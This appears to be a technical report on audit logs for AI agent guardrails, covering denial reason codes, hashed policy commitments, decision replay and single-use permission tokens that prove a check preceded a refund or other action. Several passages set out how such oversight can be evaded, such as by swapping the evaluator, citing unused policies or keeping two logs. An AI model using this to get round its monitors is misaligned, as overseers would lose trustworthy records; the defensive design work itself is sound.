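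Heartbeats can't replace evaluation records. A heartbeat shows only that a process is running, and a running classifier may receive no requests. In the LiteLLM fault, the gateway otherwise worked normally while it skipped a guardrail, so a heartbeat from either the gateway or the guardrail could have continued throughout. A completed verdict at 13:49 is better evidence than a heartbeat at that time because the classifier had to handle a real request to produce the verdict. Heartbeats are most useful at night and other quiet times, when there are few verdicts.

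A company therefore needs to log when each check starts, stops or is reconfigured, and to keep a separate stream of heartbeats. Farley's format has receipts for configuration changes and for the start and end of agents and sessions, but it doesn't list a heartbeat event. A company could define more receipt types for its classifiers.

### A log that contains only decisions

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint by the developer of the system it describes, takes a narrower approach. The system, also called Faramesh, authorises an AI agent's actions before they run, returning PERMIT, DENY or DEFER for each one. DEFER suspends the action until something changes, such as a manager approving it, and Faramesh then evaluates the action again.

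Each evaluation adds one record to the log. The record has a sequence number, the time, the policy version, the decision, and hashes of the action, the relevant system state and the previous record. Fatmi keeps tool calls and their effects out of this log because they don't show why the system let an action through.

This design meets the denial symmetry requirement because denials and permissions have the same fields and belong to the same hash chain. A DEFER record also follows B's rule, since Faramesh writes it when the action starts to wait.

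The log doesn't distinguish failures from refusals. If Faramesh times out, can't find its policy or hits an internal error, the action doesn't run, and the decision defaults to DENY or, in some cases, DEFER. In Fatmi's own test on a single computer, all 200 timeouts and emergency shutdowns ended this way. Blocking the action is the safe response, but the record has no status field to show that a failure caused it. Fifty DENY records in a minute could mean that an agent attempted 50 forbidden actions or that the policy store was down. If all of Faramesh crashes, it can't write a record.

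A reader may be able to tell some failures from refusals by repeating the decision. Fatmi requires that the same action, policy and system state always give the same result, and Faramesh can re-evaluate an old action without carrying it out. If the log has DENY and the repeat gives PERMIT, a temporary failure probably caused the DENY. The reader needs the original action, policy and state to do this, but the log contains only the policy's version and hashes of the action and state. Repeating the decision also doesn't help if the data were missing from the recorded state, because the repeat would then give DENY too.

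Faramesh can also run in a shadow mode, where its decisions are advisory. The record has no field for the mode, so a reader would need another source to tell whether a DENY was binding.

Like B's decision records, this log can't show whether any action bypassed the system. Fatmi measures this separately as coverage, which is 1 minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permission. The test software could calculate coverage because it counted attempts at the tools themselves. The reported figure for normal operation, 0.9993, is hard to interpret because Fatmi reports elsewhere that every attempt to bypass the system failed, which should make coverage 1. The calculation may have included blocked attempts.

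The company could keep Faramesh's compact format and add two fields. One would record status, so that a crash no longer looks like a refusal, and the other would record whether the decision was binding.

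## Giving each denial a reason code

A reason code is a stable, machine-readable label for why a system denied a request. Without one, a "deny" in the log shows that the system denied a refund, but not why. The classifier may have scored the refund above its threshold, the amount may have exceeded a fixed limit, or the guardrail may have failed to load its policy and blocked the refund as a precaution. If every denial has a reason code, a reader can tell these cases apart and count them.

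Kamimura's refusal format doesn't require a reason. In the August 2026 revision, a valid DENY record needs only its type, its own identifier, the time, the system's name and the identifier of the matching ATTEMPT. The violation category, risk score and written explanation are optional. The sample DENY includes all three, but its explanation is "Content policy violation detected", which would fit almost any refusal.

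### What a reason code must do

A code has to keep the same meaning across software releases. Suppose REFUND_OVER_LIMIT means that the requested refund was larger than the assistant may issue. Developers can reword the error message or raise the limit from £200 to £300 without changing the code. If they change the rule to limit a customer's total refunds in a month, they need a new code. They should never reuse a retired code, because anyone comparing two years of denials would then count unrelated ones together.

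The code, or a field beside it, also has to identify which rule fired and at what stage. A ban on sending bank details might apply both to the staff member's request and to the email the assistant writes. If the ban starts blocking harmless messages, engineers need to know which check to repair.

Finally, a reader has to be able to count the denials made for each reason, which is hard with free text. "Refund over limit", "Amount exceeds £200" and "Too large for this customer" could all describe the same rule, and a search for one phrase would miss the other two. Free text is useful for details such as the amount, so a log should have both fields, but readers should count only by code.

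These requirements suit written rules better than classifiers, because nobody has written down which features of a tool call should raise a classifier's score. The reason code can name the classifier and, if the classifier scores several kinds of harm separately, the kind whose score crossed the threshold, but anything more specific would be a guess.

A request can also break several rules at once. Suppose 100 refund requests a day break both rule A and rule B, and the guardrail stops at the first match. If it checks A first, the log has 100 denials under A and none under B. If an engineer reverses the order, the counts swap even though the requests are the same. The guardrail should evaluate all the rules where it can, then record one main code and a list of the others. Where that takes too long, the log should at least record changes to the order in which the rules are checked.

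### Docker's denial fields

Docker's sandboxes run AI agents in isolation from the rest of a computer. When an agent tries to reach a website, open a file or call a tool, Docker checks the request against a policy and writes an audit record. It classifies denials with six codes, which the table lists without their shared prefix. The last column gives likely places to start an investigation.

| Code | Meaning | What to investigate |
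|---|---|---|
| POLICY_DENY | A deny rule matched | The agent's behaviour, or a fault in the rule |
| DEFAULT_DENY | No rule allowed the request | A missing rule, or something new that the agent is trying |
| POLICY_SNAPSHOT_STALE | The stored copy of the policy had expired | The connection that delivers policy updates |
| POLICY_EVALUATION_FAILED | Docker could not load or evaluate the policy | The policy file or the software that reads it |
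| GOVERNANCE_BLOCKED | Docker could not settle how governance applied to the user | The user's account, for example membership of several organisations |
| INVALID_REQUEST | The request was malformed | The program that sent it |

Among Docker's reason codes, only POLICY_DENY means that a rule forbade the request. Docker also fails closed, denying the request, when a policy has expired, an evaluation fails or the request is malformed. Its codes distinguish these failures from ordinary denials, but Fatmi's Faramesh log does not.

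Six codes are too few to identify a faulty rule, so Docker adds the matching rule's name and a policy identifier. If no rule matched, the rule field reads "default-deny", and the reader also needs to see the target of the request. Three hundred default denials for one website probably mean that an administrator forgot to allow it, while the same number spread over 300 websites would be much stranger.

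Docker also keeps a free-text reason beside the code. In its sample denial, the text repeats the rule's identifier and adds the operation and the destination. The identifier is a long random string, which is fine for counting denials if it stays the same when somebody edits the rule. Docker's field reference doesn't specify whether it does.

The decision field has a separate value for a person's decision, so a reader can tell a user's refusal from a policy denial. But if a user dismisses a request to approve a network connection, Docker writes no second record, and the log shows only that the connection needed approval.

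Readers also have to check the enforcement mode to know what Docker blocked. In "audit" mode, Docker records the decision without enforcing the policy. The documentation introduces its sample denial as a request that a deny rule blocked, but the record's enforcement mode is "audit". By Docker's definition, that record isn't evidence that anything stopped the request.

### Codes that are too broad or too fine

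Suppose a larger company's guardrails deny 1,500 tool calls on a normal day, and a software update makes the rule against sending bank details match ordinary invoice numbers.

| Reason | Denials on a normal day | Denials after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Refund over the limit | 700 | 690 |
| Deletion of many files | 460 | 470 |
| Email to an unapproved address | 300 | 300 |
| Bank details in a message | 40 | 400 |
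| Total | 1,500 | 1,860 |

If every denial has the code POLICY_VIOLATION, the reader sees only that the total has risen by 24 per cent, from 1,500 to 1,860. Denials come in bursts and follow the working week, so the new total looks ordinary if the normal range is from 1,200 on a quiet day to 1,900 on a busy one. The rise would stand out if denials were independent, because the daily total would then typically vary by only about 39 (the square root of 1,500). With separate codes, the reader sees that one count has risen tenfold and knows which rule to examine.

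Separate codes also help a reader notice when a rule has stopped working. If the update had disabled the bank-details rule, the total would have fallen from 1,500 to about 1,460, which is easy to miss, but the rule's own count would have fallen from 40 to zero. Even allowing for bursts, a day with no denials under that code is a strong reason to check whether the rule still runs.

A change in the count doesn't prove a fault. Somebody could have made 360 real attempts to send bank details, so an engineer would have to read a sample of the denials. The engineer would also need to know how many requests the rule examined, since ten times as many denials from ten times as many emails would be normal.

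Very specific reason codes do little harm when software assigns them, because a reader can add their counts together. They cause trouble when people have to choose among them. Suppose managers who reject refunds pick from 60 reasons, including "duplicate request" and "already refunded". When a customer asks again for a refund that was already paid, one manager uses the first label and another uses the second. If their shifts change, the counts for both labels change, even though customers are making the same requests. A manager in a hurry may choose "other" every time.

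Even a short list can have overlapping categories. Kamimura's example list has only 11, including "other", but a sexual deepfake of a real person fits both the category for non-consensual intimate images and the one for deepfakes of real people. To find overlaps, a company can ask two people to code the same 100 denials independently, then merge or redefine the codes they disagree on. "Other" should require a written explanation, and somebody should read the explanations regularly and create a new code when the same explanation keeps appearing.

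### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they deny credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). A lender cannot simply refer to its internal standards or policies, or state that the applicant's credit score was too low.

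Regulation B's test for credit denials is also useful for AI refusals, such as a refusal to send an email, though the regulation doesn't cover them. The test requires a specific reason, and citing an internal policy or a failing credit score isn't enough. "Content policy violation detected" only cites an internal policy, and "Score 0.93, threshold 0.8" is equivalent to a failing credit score. Both belong in a log, but neither gives a specific reason for the refusal.

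Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses both a scoring system and human judgement must take its reasons for a denial from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a person then denies the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A cascade of classifiers like Anthropic's resembles the grey-band case, because the first classifier flags an exchange and the second decides, so the log of a denial should include both results.

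For scoring systems, the commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. This works when the total is a sum of points for factors such as income and length of employment, but a classifier that returns only one number has no such points to compare.

Lenders can explain a denial with a checklist like the sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which has 23 reasons and a space for "other". But a lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". The CFPB took the same position in a circular on AI and complex credit models. A company that adds a new classifier and files its denials under the nearest old code would be making the same mistake.

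Mortgage lenders also report their decisions to the government, using a shorter list of reasons. The CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* has nine codes for denial reasons, such as "credit history" and "collateral", and a lender can enter up to four for each application. Code 9 is "other" and requires an explanation of up to 255 characters. Several reasons on the sample form, such as "unable to verify employment", "unable to verify income" and "unable to verify residence", would fit under the single code "unverifiable information". An AI log can work the same way, with a code for each rule and a shorter list of groups for monthly reports.

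The mortgage register is also a good model of denial symmetry because it records denied applications in the same file and format as loans the lender made. It has other codes for withdrawn applications and files the lender closed as incomplete. A reader can therefore calculate the share of applications a lender denied.

Even these codes can overlap. Regulation B lets a lender either deny an incomplete application as incomplete or ask the applicant for the missing information. In the mortgage register, one lender might therefore report a denial with the reason "credit application incomplete" while another reports a file closed for incompleteness. Anyone comparing the two lenders' denial rates would need to know which practice each followed.

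### Statements of reasons in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar duty to online platforms, which must give a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Article 17, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also covers demotion, which makes a post less visible without removing it. The article has applied to online platforms of every size since February 2024, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of what social media companies reported.

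The statements also go into the European Commission's public database, a system that *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes as automated transparency. The fields in the Commission's *Research API* include a category for each statement, more detailed specifications of the category, and separate indicators for automated detection and automated decisions. The separate indicators are worth copying because a classifier might flag a refund that a manager then rejects, and a log with a single "automated" field would misdescribe one of those steps.

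The duty covers restrictions but not content a platform leaves up, so the database has the same weakness as a log that holds only denials. A researcher can count removals in each category but can't tell how many posts the platform examined and kept.

### Refusals that the model writes itself

Refusals can come from a guardrail or from the language model itself, which may answer "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" because of its training or the developer's instructions. A guardrail can record which rule or classifier denied the request, but when the model refuses, no rule has fired and the only direct evidence is the text of its answer. If that text gives a reason, the model generated it too, and it may not be the real cause.

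Even a careful log of tool calls can miss these refusals. If a staff member asks for a refund and the model declines in writing, it makes no tool call, so the classifier has nothing to check and records nothing. To capture the refusal, the company needs to log an ATTEMPT for the staff member's message as well as one for each tool call. Kamimura's DENY has no standard field to distinguish a guardrail's block from a refusal the model wrote.

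Any reason code for a model's refusal has to come from a judge, a person or another model that reads the answer afterwards and classifies it. Judges can make mistakes when an answer refuses half of a request and fulfils the rest, or includes a warning that looks like a refusal. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are refusals. A judge that recognises 90 per cent of refusals finds 180 of them. If it also mislabels 1 per cent of the other 9,800 answers as refusals, it adds 98 false ones. The log then has 278 refusals, of which about 35 per cent are false.

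The count can also change when the company updates the judge, even if the assistant behaves as before. The record should therefore state that a judge assigned the code, and include the judge's version and the time of the judgement. It should be a separate entry that refers to the original answer, so that a later judge can add a new label without changing the old one. Reports should total guardrail denials and judged refusals separately, because a guardrail's verdict is a record of what it did, while a judge's label is an estimate.

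### How much a fuller record adds

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a system that records much more than a reason. The system chooses among several ways to carry out a request, such as different services that could prepare the same report. It records the options, which ones its policy rejected, and why it chose the one it did. Chernov compared this record with an admission log, which comes from software that accepts or rejects a single proposed change to a computer system. The comparison tested whether an auditor could answer six questions from each record alone.

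| Question | Fuller decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Did any available option meet the policy? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor repeat the decision and check it? | Yes | No |

All six questions could be answered from the fuller record, but only two could be answered from the log. This evidence is weaker than the score makes it look, because Chernov wrote the questions and the test, reported in a single-author preprint, covered ten decisions by a prototype. Three of the four questions that couldn't be answered from the log are about choosing among options, and admission software only ever receives one option.

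The fuller record's clearest advantage is that an auditor can repeat the decision, which worked in all ten cases. But Chernov repeated only the final choice, by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy and comparing it with the recorded choice. Because this test relied on the recorded policy results, it would have produced the same wrong choice if the system had wrongly rejected an option.

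The prototype also put the policy's version in the text explaining each rejection instead of in its own field, so anyone counting rejections by version would have to extract it from that text. Most of the extra information would be useless for an assistant that asks permission for one refund at a time. The admission log already gave the reason for each rejection, and a company that doesn't log reasons should add them first.

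### What the requester is told

An auditor reading the log needs the rule, the stage, the score, the threshold and the policy hash, but a staff member whose refund fails needs a message explaining what went wrong and what to do next. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes 1976 legislative history with the same reasoning about credit: an applicant gains more from learning that a recent job change was the problem than from hearing that they did not meet the lender's standards.

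A detailed reason helps an honest user appeal or correct a mistake, but it also reveals part of the policy to people who want to get around it.

Under Regulation B, a lender must name the factor behind a denial but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The lender can also leave the reasons out of the first notice if it tells the applicant how to request them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

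A company can write one public message for each reason code. For REFUND_OVER_LIMIT, the log might hold the rule's identifier, the £300 limit and the £340 request. A staff member would read, "This refund is larger than the assistant can issue. A manager can review it. Reference 4417." The message is less detailed than the log but gives the same reason. The log should also record which message the company sent, so an auditor can check that people received true reasons.

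The reference number connects an appeal to the original denial, and the log should record the appeal's result. The EU database appears to lack these results. Stanford CIS (2023) published a reading of the Act under which platforms don't have to add appeals or their outcomes. If managers reverse 45 of 50 appealed denials under one reason code, that rule probably needs repair. But the reversal rate isn't the rule's error rate, because people who think a denial was correct rarely appeal, and some people who were wrongly denied a refund will give up without appealing.

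## Fixing the policy version before the decision

Suppose the log shows that the company's classifier scored a refund at 0.62 and allowed it. A reader can't tell whether that decision was correct without knowing the threshold. It was correct if the threshold was 0.70, but wrong if it was 0.60.

If the company used both thresholds that month and didn't log which one applied, it can defend either decision. If the refund turns out to be fraudulent, the company can tell the auditor that the threshold was 0.70. If the classifier had denied the refund and the customer had complained, the company could have said that the threshold was 0.60.

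Before a company applies a policy, it publishes or timestamps a cryptographic hash of the full policy, called a policy commitment. Every later record includes the hash, so the company can't substitute another policy once it knows how a case turned out.

### What the hash has to cover

The threshold is only one of the things that determine a classifier's verdict, and the commitment has to cover all of them.

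| Part of the policy | How a change could alter a verdict |
|---|---|
| Rule text | The limit for a single refund rises from £200 to £300 |
| Categories | Gift cards move from "refund" to "payment", which has a different threshold |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | After retraining, the refund that scored 0.62 scores 0.71 |
| Prompt template (fixed instructions around each request, if the classifier is a language model) | A new example of fraud raises the scores of similar refunds |
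| Threshold | A score of 0.62 passes at 0.70 and fails at 0.60 |
| Preprocessing | The software cuts long messages short and removes the suspicious part |
| Code | "Deny at or above the threshold" becomes "deny above the threshold", so a score of exactly 0.60 now passes |

Companies can easily forget to record which version of the code they ran. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents that coordinate clinical care, has a log field for the software build that produced each verdict. An auditor can then reconstruct a decision with that build instead of a later one.

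Many logs identify the policy only by a label such as "v7". An engineer can change the threshold without changing the label, or two servers can hold different files that are both called v7. Kamimura's refusal format has this weakness because its policy field is optional free text, such as "content-safety-v2", and the format defines no field for a policy hash. A hash identifies one exact version of the files, but the label is still worth keeping too because people can read it.

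### The procedure

1. Collect every part of the policy in a bundle, which can be a list of files with the hash of each one. Include the types of request the policy covers.
2. Generate a nonce, a long random number that the company uses once and keeps secret.
3. Join the nonce and the bundle, and compute the commitment, C = SHA-256(nonce ‖ bundle). SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other.
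4. Before the policy takes effect, publish C or send it to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time.
5. Write a log entry stating when C takes effect and which earlier commitment it replaces, then include C in every evaluation record.
6. When an auditor asks, hand over the bundle and the nonce. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with C.

The bundle needs a fixed format, because the same settings in a different order would give a different hash. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising AI agents on a local machine, sorts the fields before hashing. It also adds a fixed prefix to the data, one for policies and another for actions, so that nobody can pass off the hash of one as the hash of the other.

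The nonce protects the policy's contents. Suppose a former contractor has a copy of the old bundle and knows that only the threshold has changed. If thresholds have two decimal places, there are 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00. Without a nonce, the contractor could hash all 101 versions in well under a second and see which one matched C. A random 256-bit nonce makes this search infeasible. The company needs a new nonce for each version, because an auditor who has opened one commitment knows its nonce and could use it to guess the next policy if the company reused it.

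### A format that requires a commitment in advance

The organisation that publishes Kamimura's draft also has a companion format called CAP-SRP, and version 1.1 adds an entry for each policy version. *100 Charges, Zero AI Logs*, a 2026 DEV Community post with sample code, explains that the entry holds the policy's hash, its effective date, the version it replaces and a reference to an outside timestamp. Software must reject the entry if the timestamp is later than the effective date.

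The sample code doesn't enforce this rule. According to a comment in the code, a production system should check the timestamp itself, but the sample checks only that the reference isn't empty. The default value, "pending", would pass. The demonstration also uses a policy that took effect on 1 March 2026, four days before the organisation released version 1.1, so anyone who runs it records the policy after its effective date. The program still reports no violations. An auditor should open the timestamp receipts and compare the dates.

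The format links each denial to a policy entry, but the post shows no such link for approved requests. The refund that scored 0.62 and was issued needs a link as much as a denial does.

### Procedural regularity

The use of commitments to hold automated decisions to a fixed policy goes back at least to *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by Kroll and colleagues (2017). The article aimed to make decisions accountable even when an organisation has good reason to keep its rules secret. A tax authority, for example, can't publish the signs of evasion it looks for, because people would learn to avoid them. Similarly, an organisation can't publish a classifier's threshold if staff can reword a request until it scores just below that threshold.

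Their standard is procedural regularity, which means that each person can know that the organisation applied the same procedure to them as to everyone else and didn't design it to disadvantage them. Kroll and colleagues connect this with the principle in US law that rules should be general and not written for individual cases. They break it into four requirements:

- The organisation used the same policy for each decision.
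- It fully specified and recorded the policy before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment with a document in a sealed envelope, which outsiders can't read and the organisation can't change. They suggest publishing the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the US government's *Federal Register*.

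An organisation might also seal a meaningless document, or destroy the nonce and claim to have lost it. The auditor would then know that something was wrong but not what the policy had been. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the organisation and assume the worst about the missing file. The organisation can avoid this dispute by giving a trusted third party the bundle and nonce on the day it makes the commitment.

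They also describe a way to check a decision without revealing the policy behind it. The organisation commits separately to the policy, the input and the outcome, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the committed policy gives that outcome for that input, and reveals nothing else about them. As they acknowledge, their methods can be inefficient for some applications. A proof for a large classifier would have to cover every step of its computation.

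Procedural regularity does not ensure that a policy is effective. A company could commit to a threshold of 0.99, apply it to every refund and meet all four requirements while stopping almost no fraud.

### Why the rule must come first

B gives the same reason for fixing rules in advance, using deadlines as its example. Suppose the assistant promises to finish a batch of refunds and takes six hours. The company could excuse the delay by declaring afterwards that the deadline was seven hours. B would require the company to state a rule beforehand, such as three times the expected duration, and then record the deadline it gave for this batch. Without an earlier rule, a reader can't tell whether the company set the deadline in advance or invented it to excuse the delay.

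The same argument applies to a company that names its threshold only after a fraud. The company may be telling the truth, but nothing shows that the threshold existed before the refund.

B also notes that an outside timestamp proves only that a record existed by the stated time. That suits a policy, because the auditor needs to know that the policy existed by its effective date. A decision record that contains C must be newer than C, because nobody could have predicted a hash made with a random nonce. Whether the decision came before the action is a separate problem.

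The company could still rewrite last month's records to cite a different commitment, so the log also needs regular timestamps. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed mandates, timestamps batches of decision records. If the company timestamps its records in batches every hour, it has at most an hour to change which policy a record cites.

### Making the evaluator read what was hashed

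A log can include the correct hash of a policy that the classifier never used. For example, the logging software might hash the policy file on disk while the classifier still has last week's copy in memory. Every record would then cite the new policy for decisions made under the old one.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2 that prevents this mistake. It loads the policy's source text once, computes the SHA-256 hash of those bytes, and gives the same bytes to the evaluator. The program that asks for a decision can't supply its own policy name or hash. When the system restarts, it compares the policy's hash with the one stored with the log and rejects a mismatch.

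This protects against mistakes and against a dishonest calling program, but not against someone who replaces RuntimeGuard. A replacement could read the policy, compute the correct hash and then allow every request. Its records would cite the right policy and, if it had access to the signing key, have valid signatures. Beshane acknowledges this limit and adds that the system doesn't verify the model names or times that callers supply. The prototype has run only one simple policy, which matches text patterns. Beshane also measured a large slowdown when the prototype saved each record securely before answering.

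An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard described a design with zero-knowledge proofs. Beshane removed them from V2 because the proof circuit wasn't connected to the decisions, and the released prototype hadn't reproduced the performance the paper reported. Proving which evaluator ran would require a proof that covers the evaluator's computation, or hardware that attests to which program it loaded.

### Repeating a decision later

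In replay, an auditor repeats old decisions with the opened bundle. Depending on where the auditor starts, this can show afterward that the evaluator was replaced.

The easier method starts from the recorded score. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that logs each score with the exact versions of the policy and threshold, so an auditor can repeat the decision without calling a model. In the paper's tests, 42 hand-written cases run three times in each configuration produced identical records every time. Fixed rules should behave this way, and the result doesn't show whether a classifier would produce the same score again. If a replaced evaluator recorded 0.15 for a deletion that should have scored 0.93, a replay from the recorded score would confirm the wrong verdict.

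To find the false score, the auditor has to run the original tool call through the committed classifier. A log like Faramesh's doesn't contain the call, but the company can keep it in a separate store with stricter access, and the auditor can confirm that the call's hash matches the one in the record.

Running the classifier again may not give exactly the same score. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. A refund that scored 0.6003 and failed at a threshold of 0.60 might score 0.5998 on replay and pass. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance, say 0.001, for treating two scores as the same. The company should put the tolerance in the bundle, because if it could choose one afterwards, it could pick one large enough to excuse a recorded 0.62 that came back as 0.58.

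Some classifiers are language models that choose their words partly at random, so their verdicts can differ much more between runs. A dishonest operator could run such a classifier repeatedly and keep the verdict it preferred. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all the random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that an auditor can reproduce them. To stop the operator from picking a convenient seed, they would make it by combining a number from the person concerned, a secret number the operator committed to beforehand, and a hard-to-change identifier for the case.

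### Committing to several policies and choosing later

A company could also make 101 commitments, one for each threshold from 0.00 to 1.00, and timestamp them all on Monday. When an auditor asked about Tuesday's refund, the company could open whichever commitment suited it, and the timestamp would be genuine and earlier than the refund.

The log therefore has to show which version was in force. Each policy change needs its own entry in the same append-only log as the decisions, meaning the company can add entries but can't edit or remove them. If version A takes effect at entry 1 and version B at entry 5,001, then A governs the first 5,000 entries and the other 99 commitments govern none of them. RuntimeGuard has a similar rule for its signed summaries, each of which covers an unbroken run of records made under a single policy. Beshane warns that an operator could still keep two different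 logs and show each to a different reader, which only an outside witness could detect.

The AI agent asking for permission must not choose the policy version. In *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), trusted software selects the current policy. The request can add restrictions to that policy but cannot loosen it.

Requests that are in progress when the policy changes need a separate rule. Suppose a request arrives at 08:59 under version A, and the classifier scores it at 09:01 under version B. Without a rule, some requests could fall under both versions or neither. The company might decide that the policy in force at the time of the check always applies. Bhadane and colleagues treat a case with no clear governing version as a type of failure, and their controller pauses the action until somebody resolves it.

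Even if only one policy version is in effect at a time, the company could switch to version B for entry 5,001 and back to version A for entry 5,002, so that one favoured customer gets a refund. The auditor should count the decisions made under each version and ask about any version that covered very few. Requiring a minimum delay, such as a day, between committing to a version and putting it into effect also makes it harder to write a policy for a request that has already arrived.

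### A hosted model that changes under the same name

Many companies use a vendor's classifier over the internet and can't hash the model's weights because they don't have them. Their bundle can include only the vendor's name for the model, so the commitment would still match if the vendor retrained the model under the same name.

The best remedy is for the vendor to offer fixed versions and send a signed hash of the weights with each response. The company would still be trusting the vendor's statement, but the vendor would be on record if the statement were false. Without a hash, the evaluation record should show that the company identified the model only by name.

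The company can also look for changes itself by sending the classifier the same set of test requests every day and logging the scores. Suppose an update changes the verdict on 1 per cent of ordinary requests. A set of 200 tests drawn at random from those requests has a 13 per cent chance of missing the change (0.99²⁰⁰). If the update affects only 0.1 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent. The company can catch more changes by comparing scores as well as verdicts, and by including requests that normally score close to the threshold, where a small change in score is most likely to alter the verdict.

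### Emergency changes

If staff discover at 02:00 that fraudsters have learned to get refunds past the classifier, the company can't wait a day for a new threshold to take effect. It has to postpone the review and waive the minimum delay, but it can still commit to the new policy before using it. Hashing the new bundle and getting a timestamp can take seconds, because the large model files haven't changed and the company already has their hashes.

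Returning to an earlier version is even simpler, because the company has already committed to it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, lets an operator restore a version without a new policy decision only if the append-only history shows that it was once in production. The system identifies the version by its SHA-256 hash, so nobody can restore an altered copy under the old name. The company could also commit months ahead to a strict emergency policy, for example one with a threshold of 0.40, and to the conditions for using it.

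If the timestamping service is down, the company may have to apply a policy before it can get an outside timestamp. Before applying the policy, it should log the new hash, the reason for the change and who made it, then request the timestamp as soon as the service returns. CAP-SRP would reject that policy entry because the timestamp would be later than the effective date. A better rule would accept the entry but mark every decision made between the effective date and the timestamp as made under a policy without an outside timestamp. An auditor could then give those decisions less weight and check that a manager reviewed the change the next day.

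## Making the action depend on the check

A signed denial is good evidence that no money went out only if the payment system cannot pay without the classifier's approval. If the classifier's decision is only advisory, the customer may have received the refund anyway, and the denial record looks the same.

B therefore treats a denial as the simple case only if fail-closed operation is "enforced rather than declared". B uses "fail-closed" more broadly than usual, for a system in which one component both decides and enforces, so that no action can happen without a decision. A classifier that returns "deny" whenever it crashes is not fail-closed in this sense if the payment system can ignore its answer, though a company might call it that. B would require every decision record to state whether the component that produced it also enforces the decision.

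Even a guardrail that can stop the assistant may act too late. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a guardrail on the user's input runs at the same time as the agent by default. OpenAI warns in the documentation that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers, so a message could be logged as blocked even though the refund had gone out. A developer can change one setting to make the guardrail finish first. OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent is too costly or risky, as it is for an assistant that issues refunds.

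### Records that agree and records in a known order

Suppose the classifier's log has "allow" for refund 4417, and the payment system's log has a payment with the same hash. The two records agree about what happened, which B calls correspondence. This does not establish precedence (that the decision came before the action). The records would also match if the payment system had paid at 14:03 and called the classifier at 14:05 to get an approval on file.

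The timestamps don't establish whether the check came before the payment, because each system writes its own and either clock could be wrong. The classifier's signature shows at most when it signed, and the classifier has no record of when the payment was made. If a system signs its records only when an auditor asks for them, the signature shows only what the log contained that day. A hash chain fixes the order of entries within one log, but the payment is recorded in a different log.

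To establish precedence, B requires either one observer that saw both the decision and the action, or a trusted mechanism that puts the two records in order. A company that runs both systems might have such an observer, such as a gateway that handles both steps. If an outside firm makes the payments, usually no observer sees both, so the company needs the mechanism. Without either, B requires the record to state that it shows only correspondence.

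### A permission that works once

B's causal route makes the action depend on a value that did not exist before the decision. B leaves the format open, but the company could build it like this:

1. When the classifier allows a refund, the software around it generates a long random number. It signs this number together with a hash of the tool call and an expiry time. The result is the permission value.
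2. The assistant sends the permission value to the payment system with the refund.
3. The payment system checks the signature, the hash and the expiry time, and confirms that nobody has used the value before.
4. It marks the value as used, issues the refund and writes the value in its log.

The payment log then contains a number that nobody could have known before the classifier's decision, so the payment must have come later. An auditor can confirm this from the two records without trusting either clock.

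The value has to be unpredictable. If the classifier issued 4417, 4418, 4419 in order, the payment system could pay first, log 4418 and wait for the classifier to issue that number.

Each approval value must also work only once. Otherwise one approval for a £40 refund could be reused for fifty refunds, and each would pass a test that approval came before the refund. The payment system must check the value and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies of a request that arrive together could both succeed.

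The permission needs an expiry time because the value proves that the decision came first but not how recently it was made. Without one, a permission issued in March would still work in June, after the company had tightened its policy. B's rule for deadlines applies here too, so if refunds normally take 30 seconds and the company allows three times that, the permission lasts 90 seconds. A limit that is too short can make normal operation look like repeated violations. B cites a measurement from a mailing list in which this happened because a deadline cut off about three quarters of long-running work.

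The hash ties the permission to one tool call. Without it, the assistant could get approval for a £15 refund and then use the same value to issue one for £1,500.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype with a similar design for cloud servers. Several evaluators assess a proposed action, and if enough of them approve, a broker issues temporary credentials for it. The credentials cover only that action on that server, and for destructive actions they last a median of 300 seconds. Before deleting a server, the broker checks again that the server is receiving no traffic, since this may have changed after the approval.

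He and Yu's credentials specify the action, the resource, the time and any conditions, but they don't limit the number of uses. This hardly matters for deleting a server, which can happen only once, but a company that copied the design for refunds would have to add a single-use rule.

A permission value shows that somebody with the signing key approved the refund before the payment, but not that the classifier examined it. If the software that routes tool calls can sign permissions, a fault there could approve refunds that the classifier never examined. The company should therefore give the key only to the component that receives the classifier's verdict. B also warns that an attacker who takes over the component that creates the values can make false claims look verified.

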